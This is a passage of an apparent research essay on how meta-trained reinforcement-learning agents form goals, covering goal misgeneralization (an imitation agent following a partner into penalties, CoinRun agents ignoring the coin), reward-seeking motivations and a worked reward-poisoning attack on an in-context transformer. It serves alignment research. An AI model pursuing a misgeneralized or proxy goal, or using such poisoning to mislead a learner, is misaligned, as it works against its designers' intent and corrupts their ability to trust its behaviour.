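Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined a network closer to the inner learner, a transformer meta-trained on small grids and branching mazes. It receives a record of earlier exploration in a new maze and has to choose the next step towards the reward. Its outer loop trained it to copy optimal actions, not to maximize return. The researchers found no estimates of future reward good enough to guide it all the way to the goal, and no use of the squares in between, which any planner would need to consult. When they blocked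 the network's access to memories of those squares at the moment of decision, it still chose correctly.

In the grids, the transformer seems to work out the angle from its position to the goal and step in that direction. In the mazes, only 6 of 127 positions require a left or right turn, so it goes back towards the root by default and turns only where its memories mark the path to the reward. Fang and Rajan contrast this with the planning that Wang and colleagues inferred from behavior. Still, the marks appear to spread outwards from the reward as the network processes its memories, which is similar to working out a route in advance and storing it.

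Two studies from late 2026 offer contrasting evidence on whether training produces an internal search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient training can reach a depth-first search whose look-ahead roughly doubles with each added layer, although the proof relies on suitable training data with the reasoning steps written out. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a three-by-three board game. In one position with a single O and six empty squares, the model's written reasoning counted two Os and one empty square, yet its move was optimal. According to the paper, this is more consistent with the model reacting to features of the prompt than with an internal search over the actual board.

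### Whether simplicity selects one agent

One reply to the zero-probability argument is that a network uses the same weights for every history, so training that determines its behavior on scored histories also determines its behavior on unscored ones. Its behavior on unscored histories then depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions before others. This reply is correct, though incomplete. Raventós and colleagues' transformers, for example, solved tasks they had never seen, although memorizing the training tasks would have lowered their training loss.

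Simplicity is a good reason to expect something other than the table agent, at least in long trials, but it is no reason to expect the number agent rather than the light agent, since their programs differ only in which input they read. A network could also average the two inputs, which would work just as well in training. If the light were reversed, every pull would look like half a win to this agent, and it would have no preference between the arms.

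*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* finds the same difficulty for advanced AI systems in general. In its simplified model of training, an AI can earn the highest reward by seeking reward or something close to it, by seeking reward as a means to some long-term goal, or by having a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the rewarded behavior. Which one the AI ends up with depends on what the essay calls implicit priors, roughly everything apart from selection on behavior. These priors conflict. A prior toward simplicity may favor a single goal that applies everywhere, a counting argument favors long-term goals because there are so many of them, and a prior toward speed may favor the patchwork because it needs less reasoning. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that AIs that behave almost identically in training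 can produce radically different outcomes in deployment.

Training on many environments might favor the return view, but only if what a network learns about seeking reward in one environment helps it in the others. The toy model in *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* formalizes the idea that this transfer gives reward-seeking an advantage.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested whether inductive bias leads training to the same agent every time. They trained over 1,000 agents in small mazes, changing only the random seed between runs of the same experiment. The seed sets the initial weights and the training mazes. They were following up *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which had trained agents to reach a yellow line and then made them choose between a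 yellow gem and a red line.

An agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. A yellow line on a black background therefore appears in two channels that always agree, much like the number and the light. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered 100 such agents a red line and a green line, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. On textured backgrounds, most agents favored the yellow gem over the red line, which the researchers suspect was due to the textures' uneven colors. Inductive bias can thus lead most agents to the same choice in one setting and leave them about evenly split in a similar one.

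These agents had no memory, so they are not meta-learners, and a preference for a color channel is a modest goal. But the experiment shows that agents trained by the same procedure can be similarly competent and still have different preferences. In a further set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who tested a dozen of the 512 would have had about a 2% chance of finding it.

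## Whether behaviour can tell a prior from an objective

Ramanauskas and Şimşek had to test their agents outside the training mazes to find out which color each one preferred. A learner's choices on the training tasks do not fully separate its prior from its objective. A Bayes-optimal learner multiplies the probability of each task by the reward an action would earn there, and its choices depend only on these products, so a task can weigh heavily either because the learner assigns it a high probability or because there is a lot to gain in it.

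### The same choices from different beliefs

Suppose a learner faces either task A or task B and makes one choice. Action a pays only in task A, and action b pays only in task B. Two learners differ in what they believe and what they value:

- The high-stakes learner gives task A a prior probability of 1/2 and values success there at 2.
- The confident learner gives task A a prior probability of 2/3 and values success there at 1.

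Both value success in task B at 1. Before choosing, they see some evidence h, which matters only through the likelihood ratio L = P(h | A) / P(h | B). By Bayes' rule,

value of a / value of b = (prior odds of A) × L × (payoff in A / payoff in B)

The ratio is 1 × L × 2 for the high-stakes learner and 2 × L × 1 for the confident one. Both equal 2L, so both learners choose a whenever L is above 1/2. More evidence cannot separate the learners, because it multiplies both ratios by the same number.

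| L | High-stakes learner: probability of A | Its values for a and b | Confident learner: probability of A | Its values for a and b | Choice of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.60 and 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.89 and 0.11 | a |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 and 0.33 | a |
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.40 and 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.67 | b |

The same trade works for any number of tasks and for whole trials with exploration. Let V(π, θ) be the expected total reward of policy π in task θ. Multiply the prior of each task by any positive number c(θ), divide by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1, and divide the rewards in that task by c(θ):

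Σ [c(θ) · P(θ) / Z] · [V(π, θ) / c(θ)] = (1/Z) · Σ P(θ) · V(π, θ), with the sums running over all tasks θ

Every policy's score changes by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

A side bet can distinguish the confident learner from the high-stakes learner if the high-stakes learner values only the original prize at double. Suppose each learner is offered a ticket that costs 0.60 and pays 1 in task A. The confident learner should buy it, and the high-stakes learner should refuse because it gives task A only a 50% chance. But if everything the high-stakes learner gains or loses in task A counts double, the ticket is worth ½ × 2 × 0.40 − ½ × 0.60 = 0.10 to it, so it buys too.

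The three views of the learner's goal begin to differ here. On the return view, the payoffs are whatever the outer algorithm counted, so only the prior is unknown. On the inferred-reward view, the learner has beliefs about the reward rule and its goal comes from that rule, so at most one of the two descriptions can be true of it. On the third view, training selected the threshold L > 1/2 and nothing more specific. A network can apply that threshold by adding one stored number, log 2, to log L and checking whether the result is positive, and that stored number is neither a prior nor a payoff.

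### Why forecasts reveal more than choices

An action shows only which option a learner rated highest. If the learners instead had to forecast which task they were in, the difference between them would show, because one would answer 50% and the other 67%. Networks trained on log-loss have to give forecasts like this, and the mixture derivation showed that only one forecast minimises their average loss.

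The loss must count equally in every task, though. If the outer algorithm doubled the log-loss in task A, the best network would forecast as if task A were twice as common. The forecasts would still reveal the network's implicit prior, but that prior would no longer match how often the program drew each task.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a similar contrast for AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with a prior over all computable environments and maximizes expected reward. The prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. For a system that only predicts a computable sequence, changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee exists for AIXI. A predictor sees what happens next whatever it forecasts, so it eventually sees evidence against a bad prior.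 An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a false belief about an action can lead it to avoid that action forever.

Their dogmatic prior uses this, and it can be built for any computable policy π and small number ε. It assigns probability 1/(1 + ε) to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives no reward from then on if the agent deviates. It assigns the remaining ε/(1 + ε) to the normal environment. As long as the agent follows π, both environments produce the same observations, so the probabilities never change. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected value of deviating is less than ε, so the agent sticks to π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε at 1%, a bandit player could keep pulling an arm that gives a reward 3% of the time and never try one that gives the same reward 97% of the time.

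For an agent with a finite lifetime, a dogmatic prior can make any policy the only optimal one on the histories that policy produces. Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which all policies are equally good. An observer who is free to choose the prior can therefore describe any behavior as reward maximization. But the dogmatic prior is very artificial, and a meta-trained network would be unlikely to acquire it unless most of its training tasks punished deviation from the policy.

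### What it means to call a policy Bayesian

Calling a policy Bayesian rules out more when the set of tasks and the reward are fixed, but still not much. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well in every task and better in at least one. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem shows that, under certain conditions, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. According to *Bayes class and Wald class*, Wald's version essentially assumes that the space of tasks is compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and includes its own edges. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) calls Wald's conditions quite strong. Without compactness the theorem can fail, and the class of Bayes-optimal policies has to be extended to include policies that are only limits of Bayes-optimal ones.

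Always pulling the left arm of a two-armed bandit is admissible, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every case and better in some, because nothing beats it when the left arm is better. It is also Bayes-optimal for a prior that is certain the left arm is better. So being Bayes-optimal for some prior means little more than being admissible. Mikulik and colleagues made the much stronger claim that their networks matched the Bayes-optimal solution for the particular distribution they were trained on. That claim was testable, because the solution could be worked out in advance and the networks could have failed to match it.

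The label also does not show that a system computes with probabilities. Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) give the same warning about Bayesian models of people.

### Observers who cannot assume good planning

So far the observer has at least known that the learner makes the best choices for its prior and its payoffs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They write an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns reward functions into policies. The observer knows the policy and has to recover the pair. Any reward function fits any policy, because some planner maps the one to the other. At least three trivial pairs always fit:

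- a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that seeks the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

The table agent from the number-and-light example resembles the pair with no reward at all.

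Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it does not help to prefer the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest program can produce. A short program can compute the policy from any pair that fits, then build a trivial pair from that policy. The trivial pairs therefore need programs at most a small constant longer than the simplest pair does. Reversing both parts of a pair also adds almost nothing to the program's length. For example, a bandit player that wants payments and plans well is about as simple as one that hates payments and plans so badly that it keeps collecting them.

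An observer who knows that an agent is optimal can recover its reward function, up to harmless changes of scale, by watching it under enough different dynamics. But if the agent's planner is unknown, watching it in more environments does not necessarily help, because the reversed pair keeps fitting in each new one.

The proofs reasonably assume a programming language in which simple operations such as negation have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the decomposition most people would accept for a human being is more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to record every bias. This conjecture applies poorly to a bandit player with few biases to record. The designers of such a network also know that it scores close to the maximum on a known reward. They can sensibly conclude that it plans well for that reward, but they still need what Armstrong and Mindermann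 call a normative assumption, since the reversed pair gets the same score.

### Agents trained to avoid risk and ambiguity

The trade between beliefs and values also appears in trained networks. An ordinary Bayes-optimal agent maximises only the average reward. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, changed meta-training to produce agents that respond to risk, where outcomes vary but their probabilities are known, and to ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown.

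To produce sensitivity to risk, they made the environment react to the agent's own expectations:

1. The agent acts, and the program draws ten candidate outcomes with their normal probabilities.
2. The agent's network estimates the value V of each candidate.
3. The program picks one candidate, with a chance proportional to e^(βV), and makes it the real outcome.
4. The network learns from that outcome in the usual way.

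If β is negative, the environment favors outcomes that the agent considers bad. If β is positive, it favors the good ones. For small β, the value that the agent learns for an action is approximately

Q(a) ≈ (average value of the outcomes) + β · (variance of the values)

Grau-Moya and colleagues had the agents choose between two urns of ten marbles. Drawing a green marble paid 1, a white one 0 and a red one −1. One urn held only white marbles, and the other held one of the 66 possible mixtures. In one experiment the agents could see the contents. At β = −1 they chose the white urn most of the time. As β rose, they chose the mixed urn more often, especially when its payoffs varied a lot. At β = 0 they were nearly neutral about risk. In another experiment the agents had to learn the contents over 20 draws, and the pattern was the same. With β at zero or below, they always drew first from the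 urn whose marbles were all one color, where a single draw reveals the contents.

It seems natural to call the agents with negative β risk-averse. Economists often model risk aversion with exponential utility, which assigns an uncertain reward u the value

Q_F = (1/β) · log Σ P(o) · e^(β·u(o)), with the sum running over all outcomes o

An appendix by Grau-Moya and colleagues derives the same value from a tilted belief, which shifts probability toward bad outcomes when β is negative:

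P̃(o) = P(o) · e^(β·u(o)) / Z

Q_F = (average of u under P̃) − (1/β) · KL(P̃ ‖ P)

An agent with accurate beliefs and exponential utility therefore gives each action the same value, Q_F, as an agent with linear utility that uses tilted beliefs, P̃, and adjusts for how much they differ from the accurate ones. The trained agents leave out that adjustment and learn the plain average under P̃, which equals Q_F only when β is zero or tends to infinity.

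The values differ, but on the marbles one can still match the choices exactly by doubling β in the exponential utility. Consider an ideal agent trained at β = −1 with very many candidate outcomes. It prefers the mixed urn to the white one only if the green marbles outnumber the red by more than e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. It therefore turns down an urn with eight green marbles and two red ones, and accepts one with nine and one. At least three descriptions fit all of its choices between these urns:

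- It is neutral about risk but expects green from the eight-and-two urn only 35% of the time.
- It expects green 80% of the time and has exponential utility with β = −2.
- It expects green 80% of the time, is neutral about risk, and minds a red marble 7.4 times as much as it likes a green one.

The agent's training history favors the tilted belief. During training, the program interfered with the draw, so the eight-and-two urn yielded green less than half the time. The agent looks timid if we go by the urn's label, but it is well calibrated to its own experience, which nobody could learn from its choices alone.

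To study ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues first trained 20 networks separately on urns of red, white and green marbles. The networks' value estimates were similar for familiar urns but differed when an urn held a new color. Another network was then trained to choose between urns using only the average and spread of those 20 estimates. Its training urns also included blue marbles, which were new to the 20 networks and always gave the same reward. In the tests, yellow marbles replaced the blue ones. As the share of yellow marbles in the mixed urn grew, the agent increasingly avoided that urn if the reward for blue had been −1, and increasingly preferred it if the reward had been 1 or 2.

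The effect also appeared in a small grid world with 20 scattered marbles. Agents that had lost reward from blue marbles picked up fewer of the unfamiliar gray ones than agents that had gained from blue. They also collected slightly fewer green marbles, since steering around both red and gray makes it harder to reach all the green ones.

An observer could say that the cautious agents dislike ambiguity, or that they expect unfamiliar marbles to be bad. Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that a single prior cannot explain ambiguity aversion in general, and they cite the economist Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments with urns. Suppose someone avoids an urn of unknown contents because they think it is mostly red, the losing color. If the payoffs of red and green are swapped, this person should want the unknown urn, but in Ellsberg's cases people still avoid it. The swap rules out a fixed belief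 about the colors, but not the belief that the marbles will turn out to be whichever color is bad, which is the kind of environment the agents with negative β were trained in. In the urn tests of trained agents, green was always worth 1 and red −1, so the tests could not distinguish a dislike of ambiguity from even a fixed belief about the colors.

### What designers can find out

The people who train a network know far more than someone who only watches it choose, such as how often the program drew each task. If it drew task A half the time, and the learner's prior matches, then the threshold of L > 1/2 implies that success in A is worth twice as much as success in B. This is a strong reply to Leike and Hutter's construction, since the prior can no longer be chosen freely. The reply is weaker for networks with limited training or capacity, such as the transformers of Raventós and colleagues,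 whose implicit prior could be much broader than their list of training tasks.

Designers can also vary tasks and payoffs separately. *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing* (Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar, 2012) did this with people reproducing time intervals, varying both the distribution of the intervals and how errors affected the feedback. Designers could train a network on trials that vary the payoff for task A and show the network its current value. With no other evidence, a learner that switches to action a once the payoff exceeds 1 has a prior of 1/2 on task A, and one that switches at 0.5 has a prior of 2/3. This measurement assumes that a unit of payoff counts equally in both tasks. Without that assumption, the rescaling by c(θ) still leaves behaviour unchanged, however many payoffs the designers try.

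Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, found a way to test for separate beliefs and values without relying on the final choices. They call two combinations of prior and cost metamers if the same policy is optimal for both. In experiments with people, they switched from one combination to its metamer and looked at how the participants responded. Someone who has learned only a policy by trial and error has no reason to change it, but someone with separate models of the prior and the costs has to revise both, and may behave differently until both are up to date.

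The two learners above are metamers and illustrate the idea. Suppose the world changes from the high-stakes combination to the confident one. A learner that adapts to the new payoff first will briefly combine a prior of 1/2 with a payoff of 1, and will choose *a* only if L is above 1. A learner that adapts to the new task frequencies first will briefly combine a prior of 2/3 with a payoff of 2, and will choose *a* whenever L is above 1/4. Both thresholds eventually return to 1/2.

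People's behavior supported separate models in an interval timing task, but not in a task where they had to adjust their movements to rotated visual feedback. Bayesian theory had previously explained both tasks well, even though people learned them differently. An RL² network's weights are frozen after training, so the test would have to be adapted. Researchers could resume training after the switch, or meta-train on trials in which the task frequencies and payoffs change partway through.

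A network's other outputs may help as well. The agents of Grau-Moya and colleagues estimate a value for each action, and these estimates can separate the two factors when choices cannot. In the table above, the high-stakes learner values a and b at 1.00 and 0.50 after neutral evidence, and at 0.40 and 0.80 when L is 1/4. Dividing each value by that action's payoff gives a probability, and the two probabilities must add up to 1 in each case. Only payoffs of 2 for a and 1 for b satisfy both equations. This works because the value estimates are forecasts of reward, but a learner's ability to forecast a reward does not show that the reward is its goal.

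Finally, researchers can look for the prior in the network's internal activity, as some neuroscientists have done in the brain. In *Bayesian Computation through Cortical Latent Dynamics*, Sohn, Narain and colleagues (2019) found that prior beliefs warp patterns of activity in the frontal cortex in a way that helps combine them with sensory evidence. Recurrent network models showed the same warping. But Lengyel (2025) points out that the same neural responses can imply different codes, depending on the world model one assumes, and proposes testing that model first by checking whether stimuli with the same posterior produce the same responses. This test would not distinguish the high-stakes learner from the confident one, because for both, two histories give the same posterior exactly when they have the same L.

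Lengyel's other proposal, which compares the relationships between posteriors with the relationships between responses, could in principle distinguish the two learners. The posterior after neutral evidence is a mixture of the posteriors at L = 1/4 and L = 4, with equal weights for the high-stakes learner and weights of 40% and 60% for the confident learner. However, when applied to the full distribution of responses, the method should find a match only if the responses act as samples from the posterior, and meta-training doesn't require a network's memory to work that way.

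## What trained learners do when test conditions break the training pattern

A cruder way to find out what an agent pursues is to break a pattern that held throughout its training and watch what it does. The most informative case is a Google DeepMind agent that learned to imitate, described in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). The agent has a memory, receives its past reward as an input and works out each new task while its weights stay fixed, so it is an inner learner in the same sense as an RL² network. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe their method as memory-based meta-learning and expect the resulting agent to be approximately Bayes-optimal.

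### A partner that is always right

The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional landscape with bumps, obstacles and several colored spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a hidden cyclic order, which the program draws anew for each trial. The agent earns a point for the first sphere it visits, whichever one that is, and for each correct sphere after that. It loses a point for a wrong sphere, which becomes the new starting point. Following the cycle backwards earns the same reward. With five spheres, a random guess at the whole order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

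In training the agent has company. A scripted partner knows the order and visits the spheres correctly. The agent's reward depends only on its own visits, so it earns nothing for following as such, but two features of the training push it to pay attention to the partner:

- **Dropout.** The partner switches between visible and hidden at random moments. An earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), gives a starting rate of about 20 switches per trial of 1,800 steps. To keep earning while the partner is hidden, the agent has to remember the order.
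- **An auxiliary loss.** Besides maximizing return, the outer algorithm trains the network to predict where the partner is. The prediction shapes the network's memory without adding any reward. Agents trained without this loss treated the partner as background noise and scored nothing.

Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much an agent gains from its partner with this formula:

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo) / E

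E is the partner's score. A_full is the agent's score when the partner is visible throughout, A_solo when the partner is never visible, and A_half when the partner is visible for the first half only. The formula gives about 0 for an independent agent, 0.75 for one that follows well but forgets, and 1 for one that follows and remembers.

In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent went through four phases of training. It learned to move around, then to follow its partner, then to remember. Finally it learned to work alone. It tried spheres, worked out the order from the results, and then ran the cycle more efficiently than its partner. At that point CT fell back towards 0.

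The agent in the tests below never reached that last, independent phase. Its training used a curriculum that made the tasks harder whenever CT rose above 0.85 and easier whenever it fell below 0.75, which kept the partner useful. According to the 2022 version, the researchers avoided the independent phase on purpose because they wanted to study imitation. Their choice of tasks therefore favored an agent that depends on its partner, although the reward rule did not include the partner.

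### A partner that is always wrong

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the trained agent with three partners: the usual expert, a random one, and an "anti-expert" that always heads for a wrong next sphere. They ran 100 random seeds for each partner, using large worlds with obstacles and five spheres, and kept the partner visible throughout.

The agent followed the anti-expert from sphere to sphere while receiving the penalties through its reward input. It gains a point for the first sphere and loses one for each sphere after that, so it scores 2 − n after n spheres, or −8 after ten. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent still had its skills, since it found its way around the obstacles. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which they count as a capability failure rather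 than a goal failure.

Bhoopchand and colleagues had already seen something similar. They and the 2022 version plot single trials under four conditions:

| Partner | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Absent for the whole trial | Failed to solve the task |
| Correct, then hidden after 900 steps | Carried on in the correct order |
| Correct, then wrong after 900 steps | Followed the partner to the wrong spheres |
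| Wrong, then hidden after 900 steps | Repeated the wrong order alone |

The third row is the most revealing, because the agent followed its partner into penalties even though it had a rewarded route in memory. By the time the partner went wrong, the agent had been visiting the spheres in the correct order for 900 steps, which was enough for it to continue alone if the partner had vanished.

Unfamiliar partners generally did not confuse the agent. Its training partners never moved randomly, but it coped with a partner that did so half of the time. It could still recall the route afterwards if the partner moved randomly no more than 30% of the time.

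### A wrong goal, a wrong prior or no goal at all

Shah and colleagues say that the agent's goal was to imitate its partner, whereas the intended goal was to visit rewarding spheres. On this reading, the agent is inner misaligned in Leike's sense. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when a model that is capable of the intended goal behaves consistently with a different one, meaning that its behavior achieves the different goal well. Their definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally.

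It is not certain that this agent meets the capability condition. To do well beside the anti-expert, it would have to find the order by itself, and it fails when alone. But Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it good at the task. The small-world experiment suggests that further training can teach an agent that already follows to also explore independently, but it is unknown whether a little tuning would be enough in large worlds.

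Defenders of the inferred-reward and return views can say instead that the agent pursued reward and had a bad prior. Partners never erred in training, so it trusted them. One can work out how strong that trust would have to be. Let ε be the prior probability that the partner is wrong, and let δ be the probability of a penalty when the agent is following a correct partner, for instance through clumsiness. Suppose that following a wrong partner brings a penalty with probability 1 − δ. After k penalties in a row,

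odds that the partner is wrong = ε / (1 − ε) × ((1 − δ) / δ)^k

With δ at 1%, each penalty multiplies the odds that the partner is wrong by 99. A learner that gave wrong partners a prior probability of one in a million would raise that probability to 49% after three penalties and 99% after four. To keep trusting the partner through 20 penalties, it would need a prior below about 10⁻⁴⁰. So the prior would have to be zero or very close to it, or the learner would have to treat penalties as almost uninformative.

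Training may well have taught the agent something like the latter. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, E, and the agent enters D by mistake on the way from A to B. It loses a point at D and another when it rejoins its partner at B, because B is not next to D in the cycle. At C it starts earning again. So when the partner was correct, a penalty meant that the agent had strayed and should return to the partner. The penalties would continue for longer only if the agent made more mistakes.

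The bad-prior account also has trouble explaining what the learner does when its partner goes wrong halfway. If the learner were certain that partners never err and that the order never changes, the partner's second route would contradict the first, and Bayes' rule would not define a posterior. If it had even slight doubt that partners are always right, it should have gone back to the route that had been earning reward.

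The third view, that training fixes no goal outside the training tasks, needs no such extreme beliefs. While a correct partner is showing the order, the rewards add no information about it:

P(order | partner's route, rewards) = P(order | partner's route)

The rule "follow the partner if it is visible, and otherwise repeat the route it showed" would therefore have earned nearly the full return in training without using the reward input. It also predicts every row of the table. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a neuron in the network's memory that fires while the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the agent has received a positive reward, which is a small piece of evidence that the agent follows this rule.

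This explanation fits best, but the agent does more than repeat habits. It steers towards its partner's route through unfamiliar terrain, which is enough for Demski's broad category of mesa-control. In these trials, an agent with the goal of imitation would behave almost the same as one that follows a rule, but their behaviour could differ in other situations. For example, an agent that wanted to imitate might look for a partner that had disappeared, while the rule gives it no reason to.

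### Tests that would separate the readings

The anti-expert changes both the partner's reliability and the payoff for following it. A correct but very slow partner would change only the payoff. A learner that treats its partner as reliable and has reward as its objective should learn the order in one lap and then overtake, because more laps earn more points, while a learner whose objective is imitation should stay behind. The partner would have to be much slower than any in training, since slow training partners would already have rewarded overtaking.

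An even simpler test would change only the reward input. Researchers could cut that input or reverse its sign while the agent's partner is behaving correctly. An agent that uses rewards would then hesitate or leave, while one that ignores them would carry on as before.

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest another test to find out whether the agent memorizes a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres. The test would move the spheres at the moment the partner disappears but keep their order the same. The distinction also matters for identifying the agent's goal, because "go where the partner went" and "visit the spheres the partner visited" are different goals.

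A broader test would train several agents, each with partners that err at a different rate, such as 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of trials. If the agents maximize reward under the prior they were trained on, the number of penalties they tolerate should fall as the formula above predicts. This would show whether the Bayesian description holds once the training distribution includes bad partners, but it would not reveal what the original agent pursued.

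Researchers could also read the network's forecasts of reward. An agent that seeks reward but misjudges where it is should forecast +1 before each wrong sphere, while an imitator with accurate forecasts should predict −1 and go to the sphere anyway. However, an experiment with a simpler agent showed that the part of a network that forecasts reward can disagree with the part that chooses actions.

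### Coins, cheese and keys

That experiment comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which is also the source of the earlier color tests with the yellow gem and the red line. Its main agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

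The agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the coin's presence had no detectable effect on those values. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases. In place of the coin, the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. The sphere agent's reward forecasts might therefore show what its critic had learned but be misleading about its actor.

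Other environments gave similar results:

- In a maze, the agent learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and later went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. It kept relying on location even when the training mazes scattered the cheese over part of the corner, until that region was quite large.
- In a game where keys open chests and only opened chests pay, training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys that it could not use.
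- In the choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

These agents had no memory. Each was a feedforward network that received only the current image, without any reward input. They were therefore not inner learners and could not have detected that their strategy had stopped earning reward. Their behavior supports the third view by showing that training can leave a goal undetermined, but it does not show how a learner that observes its reward would respond.

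Shah and colleagues repeated the coin experiment with a network that had memory, a 256-unit LSTM, and got the same result. The agent scored almost as well when the coin was invisible, so it was probably touching the coin by accident. The agent had little chance to use its memory to correct itself, because the only reward comes from touching the coin, which ends the level. The sphere experiment is stronger evidence because the agent received repeated penalties while it could still change course.

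*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which reported the original coin experiment, also tries to measure whether behavior is goal-directed. It compares how well two families explain a path: agents that head for some location, and "devices" that react to what is in front of them. A path that led efficiently to the wrong place got a probability above 99.9% of coming from an agent, and a wandering path got 7%. But the paths were made by hand, and the devices could observe only the kind of cell they were facing. The comparison left out lookup tables indexed by position, which could also produce the efficient path.

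An agent's own success can also create conditions that break the training pattern. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent gains points for apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. In training runs of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always around, so shields were valuable. In test runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like agents trained on runs of 200.

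### Reversed, missing and poisoned rewards

Reversing the rewards on an ordinary bandit does not show whether a learner pursues reward. As in the example with the number and the light, a learner with a uniform prior cannot detect the reversal from the observed rewards alone, because a good arm simply looks like a bad one. A Bayes-optimal learner will settle on the arm with the lower true reward whether its objective is true reward, in which case the evidence misleads it, or high observed numbers, which that arm supplies.

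Replacing every reward with zero is similarly uninformative. After ten zeros from each arm, a learner with the uniform prior estimates each payout probability at 1/12 and keeps switching between arms that look equally poor. Such tests are useful only if the learner has another source of information that can contradict the reward input, such as the sphere agent's partner.

In a poisoning attack, an adversary corrupts some of the rewards to make the learner fail. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, studied such attacks on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. This network reads a history of actions and rewards from an unfamiliar task and outputs the action it predicts to be best. Its outer loop is supervised, so it learns from examples of optimal actions rather than from its own return. The attack happens only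 at test time, so it affects the history the network reads but not its weights.

On bandits, the attacker adds a fixed amount φ(i) to the reward from arm i in a fraction ε of the steps. If the arm's true average is μ(i), the learner observes an average of

μ(i) + ε · φ(i)

Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0.2, and an attacker corrupts 40% of the steps. If the attacker subtracts 0.8 from the better arm's rewards on those steps and adds 0.8 to the worse arm's, the observed averages become 0.48 and 0.52. A learner that trusts these averages will come to prefer the worse arm and grow more confident in that preference with more pulls.

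A learner that expected attacks could do better from the same data. Ordinary rewards here are 0 or 1, so a reward of 0.2 or −0.8 from the good arm reveals the attack, and the learner could subtract its effect. A plain bandit prior assigns such rewards zero probability, just as the trick-coin learner's prior excluded a coin of bias 0.8.

Sasnauskas and colleagues trained a transformer to expect attacks. Their procedure repeats the following steps:

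1. The transformer plays many tasks, and each task has its own attacker.
2. Each attacker learns by reinforcement to lower the transformer's true reward, and pays a penalty if its changes exceed a budget.
3. The transformer learns to name the truly optimal action from the corrupted history.

The resulting network clearly outperformed standard algorithms, including some designed for corrupted rewards, on bandits with learned attackers. It also outperformed them against attackers that adapt to the learner's past behavior, and on tasks with several states.

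This result bears on the earlier dispute over whether a learner treats its reward input as a goal or as evidence. Here the rewards the network observed in training could differ from the true rewards, and it learned to choose actions with high true reward even when the observed rewards favored others. The network therefore uses its reward input as fallible evidence. But its training labels gave the right answer in every task, so the result shows that designers can train a network to use reward this way, not that a network would do so after ordinary RL² training, in which observed and true rewards always agree.

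### More varied training

Adversarial training is one form of a more general remedy, which is to train on cases that break the pattern. For the sphere agent, Bhoopchand and colleagues propose partners that make mistakes or have their own goals, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when to explore alone. By the formula above, with 1% of partners wrong and δ at 1%, an ideal learner would be undecided after one penalty, and after two it would be 99% sure that its partner was wrong. It would also need a better strategy than following that partner. In a five-sphere game, two of the other four spheres are correct next steps from the first one, so a random guess among them is right half the time, but the agent must have learned to use the results of its guesses.

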